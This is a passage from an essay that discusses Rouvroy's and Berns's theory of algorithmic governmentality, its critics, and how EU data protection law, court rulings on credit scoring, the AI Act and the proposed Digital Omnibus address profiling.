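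Rouvroy did not always keep to the distinction. Later in the same talk, she said of people who receive personalised alerts that "there is no longer any subject in fact". This goes well beyond the 2013 article, which rejected the idea of pure desubjectivation, so the disclaimers she wrote with Berns do not apply to everything she has said on her own.

Rouvroy was not a determinist, since she listed things that escape recording and from which people could draw resistance. These were the past that never happened, such as abandoned projects and unrealised utopias; the future, because nobody knows everything a person could still do; and misery and pity, which a human judge can take into account. Stiegler objected that everything can be digitised, and that the real issue is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He had worked with the French national library on software that used calculation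 to help people interpret. His argument against determinism is stronger because it does not depend on finding something that sensors cannot record. For example, even if a court records a plea for mercy perfectly, somebody still has to decide how to respond to it.

The media scholar Lotte Warnsholdt, who discusses Rouvroy but not Berns, writes in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?* (2021) that such diagnoses do not mean the future is already written. Her title comes from Immanuel Kant, who asked how anyone could know history in advance and answered that fortune-tellers can, if they bring about the events they foretell. On this reading, an accurate forecast may reflect power over people rather than insight into them, and this kind of power can fail. Warnsholdt adds that people who hear the future described as closed may come to see themselves differently, whether or not the description is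 true.

### A new form of power, or capitalism again

Maxime Ouellet, who teaches media studies at the Université du Québec à Montréal, questions whether governing by algorithm departs from the ideals of the modern world, as Rouvroy, Berns and other theorists think. In *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ouellet (2021) suggests that it may instead intensify industrial capitalism's individualism and its drive to control nature and social life by technical means, both of which were already present in modern societies.

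Ouellet traces profiling by today's technology companies to the early twentieth century, when large corporations produced more than people were used to buying, so marketers learned to watch consumers and change their habits. After the Second World War, military spending helped to absorb the corporations' surplus and paid for early artificial intelligence and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Later, programs called expert systems broke a specialist's decisions down into rules. Ouellet compares them to Taylorism, the management method that broke manual work down into separate movements. In his account, today's platforms earn a kind of rent by turning what users say to each other into data, which they sell or count as an asset.

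Ouellet keeps most of Rouvroy's description. He quotes her definition and agrees that people are losing the chance to debate the gap between a norm and the facts. But he prefers the name "algorithmic governance". He finds "governmentality" ambiguous, partly because Foucault seems to have been attracted to neoliberalism. He also thinks the practice descends from cybernetics, the post-war science of control through feedback, and "cybernetics" and "governance" share a Greek root meaning a ship's pilot.

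Fieldwork at a nuclear plant would probably not satisfy Ouellet, who complains that most research on digital technology examines particular cases and ignores domination in society as a whole. The fieldwork suggests that Rouvroy and Berns generalise too much, but Ouellet wants an even more general theory. His own historical account shows the risk of such generality. He suggests, as a hypothesis, that Herbert Simon, who was influential in both artificial intelligence and management theory, gave theoretical expression to the large post-war corporation. The parallel is suggestive, but Simon's theories and the corporation could have developed side by side without one explaining the other.

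Rouvroy (2016) considered the question five years before Ouellet's article in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, a short essay whose answers she calls preliminary and uncertain. She finds the continuity with capitalism obvious. She adopts a definition from Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, in which capitalism frees flows from whatever tied them to a particular place or form of life. Raw data fit this definition because whoever prepares them removes their connection to the life they came from. She also sees a wider managerial habit of producing figures for their own sake, whatever their social purpose.

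She also compares governing through profiles with neoliberalism, using the example of the economist Gary Becker's theory of human capital, which treats education and health as investments. Those who govern in this neoliberal way have reason to care whether people live and flourish, and they need people who make choices. Those who govern through profiles, she argues, can be indifferent to ageing and exhaustion, since they deal only with networks of data. Competition still becomes total, because software can compare everyone with everyone else, without any standard of merit, need or fairness to limit the comparison.

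Her 2014 talk contains a harsher version of the example of the insurer who prices every risk exactly. She imagined life insurers searching online forums and social media to identify customers who were victims of domestic violence, then charging them more or excluding them. This would make financial sense, but the victims would bear the cost of their own misfortune.

Rouvroy concludes that algorithmic governmentality both radicalises capitalism and neoliberalism and acts as an "immune strategy" for them. It protects them by removing whatever might interrupt them, including people who hold back from doing all they could or who imagine a different course of events.

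She and Ouellet therefore agree on a good deal. He too writes that neoliberal government relied on people to internalise market norms, and that digital technology has made it possible to automate this. They differ on how much capitalism explains, and public bodies are a useful test. A tax office that profiles fraudsters does not do it for profit. If the people it profiles have as little chance to answer as an airline's customers, bringing the platforms under public ownership would not solve the problem. Ouellet could reply that public offices have copied the methods of business, and Rouvroy's remarks about management would support him. But rulers wanted to know their populations in detail long before there were corporations to copy, as Berns showed with the Renaissance census.

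The "immune strategy" is the most doubtful part of Rouvroy's answer. Stiegler had told her in 2014 that the processes she described destroy themselves and can only fail. He mentioned Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who by Stiegler's account admitted to Congress in 2008 that he had believed economists who said consumers' reasoning could be automated. Finance already relied on calculation more than most parts of the economy, and this did not prevent that year's crisis. Marsan's remark about burglars raises the same doubt on a smaller scale, since a forecast that people respond to may become less accurate the more the police rely on it.

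## Whether European law can reach profiling

A system that will eventually destroy itself can do a lot of harm first. Someone who has just been refused a bank loan needs a remedy now, and Rouvroy and Berns doubt that European data protection law can provide one.

### Rights for individuals, profiles from crowds

In an interview with the Green European Journal, Rouvroy calls the GDPR "too focused on the individual". She argues that privacy rights protect a "fortress" around each person, whereas those who profile people care about statistical relations between fragments of many lives. Suppose a lender learns from the records of 100,000 past customers that people who apply for loans at three in the morning default more often than others. It then charges more to a night nurse who applies at that hour. The nurse can ask to see the lender's records about him and have any errors corrected, but there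 are none. The pattern came from other people's records, which he has no right to see. Refusing consent would not have helped him much either, since the lender could have learned the pattern without his data.

Rouvroy wants the EU to rely on "strong competition law" and financial penalties, and to invest in European databases and expertise. She also suggests treating data as toxic waste, not as an asset, because most data mean nothing when they are collected and cannot be recalled later. Lawmakers would then regulate the uses of data and require openness about where data come from, where they go and how the public may use them. These proposals are hard to reconcile, since a state that regards data as toxic waste has little reason to build bigger databases. Competition law would also not restrain a tax office that profiles fraudsters. But a rule about uses could help the nurse by forbidding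 lenders to consider the time of an application, no matter whose records the pattern came from.

Berns's doubts concern transparency. In *Le reste de la transparence*, Berns and Frémineur (2018) describe the call for transparency as a rival to the legal norm. They contrast it with the older principle of publicity, which applies to specific acts and leaves room for privacy. Those who call for transparency want reality to be visible all the time. An official can then, in Berns's earlier phrase, govern from reality instead of by a published rule, and anyone who objects seems to be disputing the facts.

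Their reasoning comes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Words work because people can repeat them outside their original context, but each repetition changes the meaning a little, so listeners have to interpret and correct. Data also leave their original context, but those who govern by data treat correlations as an exact copy of reality that needs nothing added before they act on it. Berns and Frémineur object to treating data as sufficient in this way, and they note that the same statistics can expose discrimination. They also accept Desrosières's point that people make data by convention, and complain that nobody debates the conventions. This position is easier to defend than the 2013 claim that profiles rest on no agreed convention.

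This argument is compatible with telling a rejected applicant why the bank said no. Explaining one decision to the person it affects is closer to publicity in their sense than to transparency. But the article gives a reason to expect little from disclosure alone. If the nurse learns that the hour of his application counted against him, he still needs someone who is obliged to listen when he explains his shifts.

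### Harkens and the creativity of law

Adam Harkens (2018), in *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, accepts much of this analysis, including the weakness of consent, but disagrees with Rouvroy about neoliberalism and the prospects for criticism. Rouvroy had contrasted government by profile with neoliberal government, which produces the subjects it needs. Harkens replies that neoliberal government only requires its subjects to take part in the market with a little self-knowledge, accurate or not, and that profiling suits this well. He borrows the phrase "government at a distance" from the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose, for arrangements in which a calculation in one place leads to action in another. A credit agency that scores people for banks is an example.

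Harkens also cares whether predictions are right, a question Rouvroy set aside. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used risk scores from a private company, Northpointe, which calculated them from 137 questions and would not disclose how. None of the questions was about race. The news organisation ProPublica found that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Lawyers can use error rates like this in their arguments.

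Harkens thinks criticism remains possible because legal practice is creative. Lawyers and judges negotiate the facts and the applicable rules together, and can give old texts new purposes. An advocate might let the other side present algorithmic evidence in order to pick it apart at trial. But Harkens also warns that lawyers have reasons to adopt such software uncritically, since it saves time and sounds persuasive, and that precedent could then entrench its use.

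The paper is conceptual, and most of its examples come from Britain and the United States. The Florida case is also mixed evidence for Harkens's optimism. Journalists found the disparity by comparing many defendants, which a defendant with a single score could not have done, and an advocate cannot easily challenge a calculation that a company keeps secret. That optimism therefore depends partly on whether judges will make companies explain their calculations. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since had two good opportunities to do so.

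### Who decides when an agency scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

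The word "solely" looks like a large loophole, and the SCHUFA case tested it. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, uses this to predict whether they will repay, and supplies the resulting score to lenders. One lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

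If the Court had accepted this defence, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender could not have explained the calculation. The Court rejected it in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

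The ruling addresses much of Rouvroy's worry about the "prescriptive force" of recommendations. A bank employee's involvement no longer exempts scoring from Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score. The ruling also addresses government at a distance by imposing a legal duty at the point where the score is calculated. The Court argued from the regulation's wording and purpose and did not refer to Rouvroy or Berns, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

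It is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants plainly does, but one that refuses 60 might be weighing the score against other things. An applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot tell which kind of bank made it. The Court did not ban credit scoring. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions, and the judges left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provided a valid one.

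Article 22 also does not cover small effects. The captive traveller who pays 50 euros more has probably not suffered a "similarly significant" effect, and neither has a viewer whose recommendations have narrowed. Rouvroy and Berns worry about the cumulative effect of such adjustments, but Article 22 applies to one decision at a time.

### The explanation a person is owed

The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer demanded "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people who face automated decisions have a right to under Article 15 of the GDPR.

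In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to this customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough.

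Rouvroy had objected to a similar right in the Council of Europe's treaty, arguing that self-learning software may have no reasoning to explain. The Court's suggestion partly avoids this difficulty. Even if engineers do not understand a network with millions of parameters, they can rerun it with a different income and tell the customer, for instance, that another 200 euros a month would have been enough.

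Such an answer explains the score without justifying it. Poullet's job candidate, who took seven years over a degree because of illness, would learn that five years would have been acceptable, which is true but doesn't help. The candidate needs to explain the illness to a person who can change the decision. Article 22 offers this when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. The judges connected the two rights, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. But they did not go as far as Rouvroy, who had proposed giving people the reasons for the decision in their individual case.

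The Court also limited secrecy by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. This helps Harkens's advocate, even if the customer never sees the formula.

The night nurse could learn that the hour of his application mattered, and perhaps by how much, but he could not inspect the other 100,000 records to find out whether the lender had mistaken nurses for gamblers.

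### Rights and bans in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their use. Its Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a human made the decision, if that human relied on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

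An employer therefore could not escape the duty by having a manager approve the software's ranking, and would have to explain the decision itself as well as the machine's part in it. This is the closest EU law comes to the right to reasons that Rouvroy proposed in 2016, but the resemblance does not show that the drafters had read her.

The right in Article 86 covers only listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, life and health insurance, public benefits and policing. Airline fares and film recommendations are not listed. A company can sometimes argue that a listed system is harmless because it performs only a narrow task, but the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

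The Act bans a few practices, and these bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using AI to score people or groups over time by their social behaviour or predicted personality, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Another forbids using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The bans meet the sceptics' complaint more directly than any right to information, since they protect people who have never heard of the system, and the ban on scoring explicitly mentions groups.

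The bans are narrow, however. The ban on predicting crime covers forecasts about a person, so it would normally not apply to software like PredPol's, which marked places on a map. Police may also use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a provisional agreement on the AI part on 7 May 2026. The Council of the EU is made up of member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, gives 29 June as the planned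 date for the Council's approval.

The rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a text that moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but depends on them to determine which systems are high-risk. On this timetable, a rejected job applicant probably cannot use Article 86 in December 2026.

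The part on data protection is still a proposal, so Article 22 remains unchanged in December 2026. The Commission wanted to reword it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, made the same criticism. The Commission says it does not intend to weaken protections. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments had dropped the change to the article's structure from their compromise text by March.

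Another change was still in the Council of the EU's June draft, which would let a decision by software count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A bank with enough staff to read every loan application might then leave the decision to a computer. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but they could answer only after the refusal, and only if they asked. Many probably never will ask, so even this minor change would remove some of the chances to answer that Rouvroy and Berns want to protect.

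The governments announced their final negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the Parliament was to settle its own position in February 2027. A draft by two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group had paused the Parliament's negotiations.

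### Anonymous data and groups

Rouvroy and Berns claim that profiling can work on anonymous data, but European law may treat some of that data as personal. De Terwangne (2022), in *Privacy and data protection in Europe*, explains that under both the GDPR and Convention 108+ a person can be identifiable even if nobody knows their name. It may be enough that somebody can single them out, for example through their phone or IP address. A shop that recognises a returning visitor in this way and adjusts its offers is very likely handling personal data.

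The Omnibus could have reduced this protection. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company merely because somebody else could identify the person it describes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the existing definition. They instead proposed new rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The Council of the EU says these rules would add to the body of the GDPR an existing test of whether a person is identifiable, which considers the means somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

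The law would still not cover truly aggregate data. Suppose a supermarket chain learns from regional sales figures that people in districts without a bus will pay more for milk, and raises the price there. The GDPR does not apply because the chain singles out nobody, even though it is steering a group by changing the group's surroundings, much as Rouvroy and Berns describe.

The GDPR does apply once an organisation uses a group pattern to judge a particular person, as SCHUFA did, but that person has little say over the pattern. Under the governments' plans for AI training, Rudl reports, companies could train AI on personal data if they had a "legitimate interest" in doing so, and people could object. But if the night nurse had been one of the lender's 100,000 past customers and had objected, the lender would have trained its software on the other 99,999 and found practically the same pattern.

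Enforcement can also be collective, because Article 80 of the GDPR allows countries to let associations bring complaints without a mandate from anyone. In a 2022 case between Meta and a federation of German consumer organisations, the Court of Justice accepted that an association can identify a category of affected people instead of naming them. An association could also collect the refusals that a single applicant cannot see, to show how strongly a bank draws on a score. That would be a collective way of contesting profiles, which Rouvroy says the law lacks. But the association would first have to know that the category existed. People who apply for loans at three in the morning, for example, do not know that they form a category, and the lender does not want to tell them.
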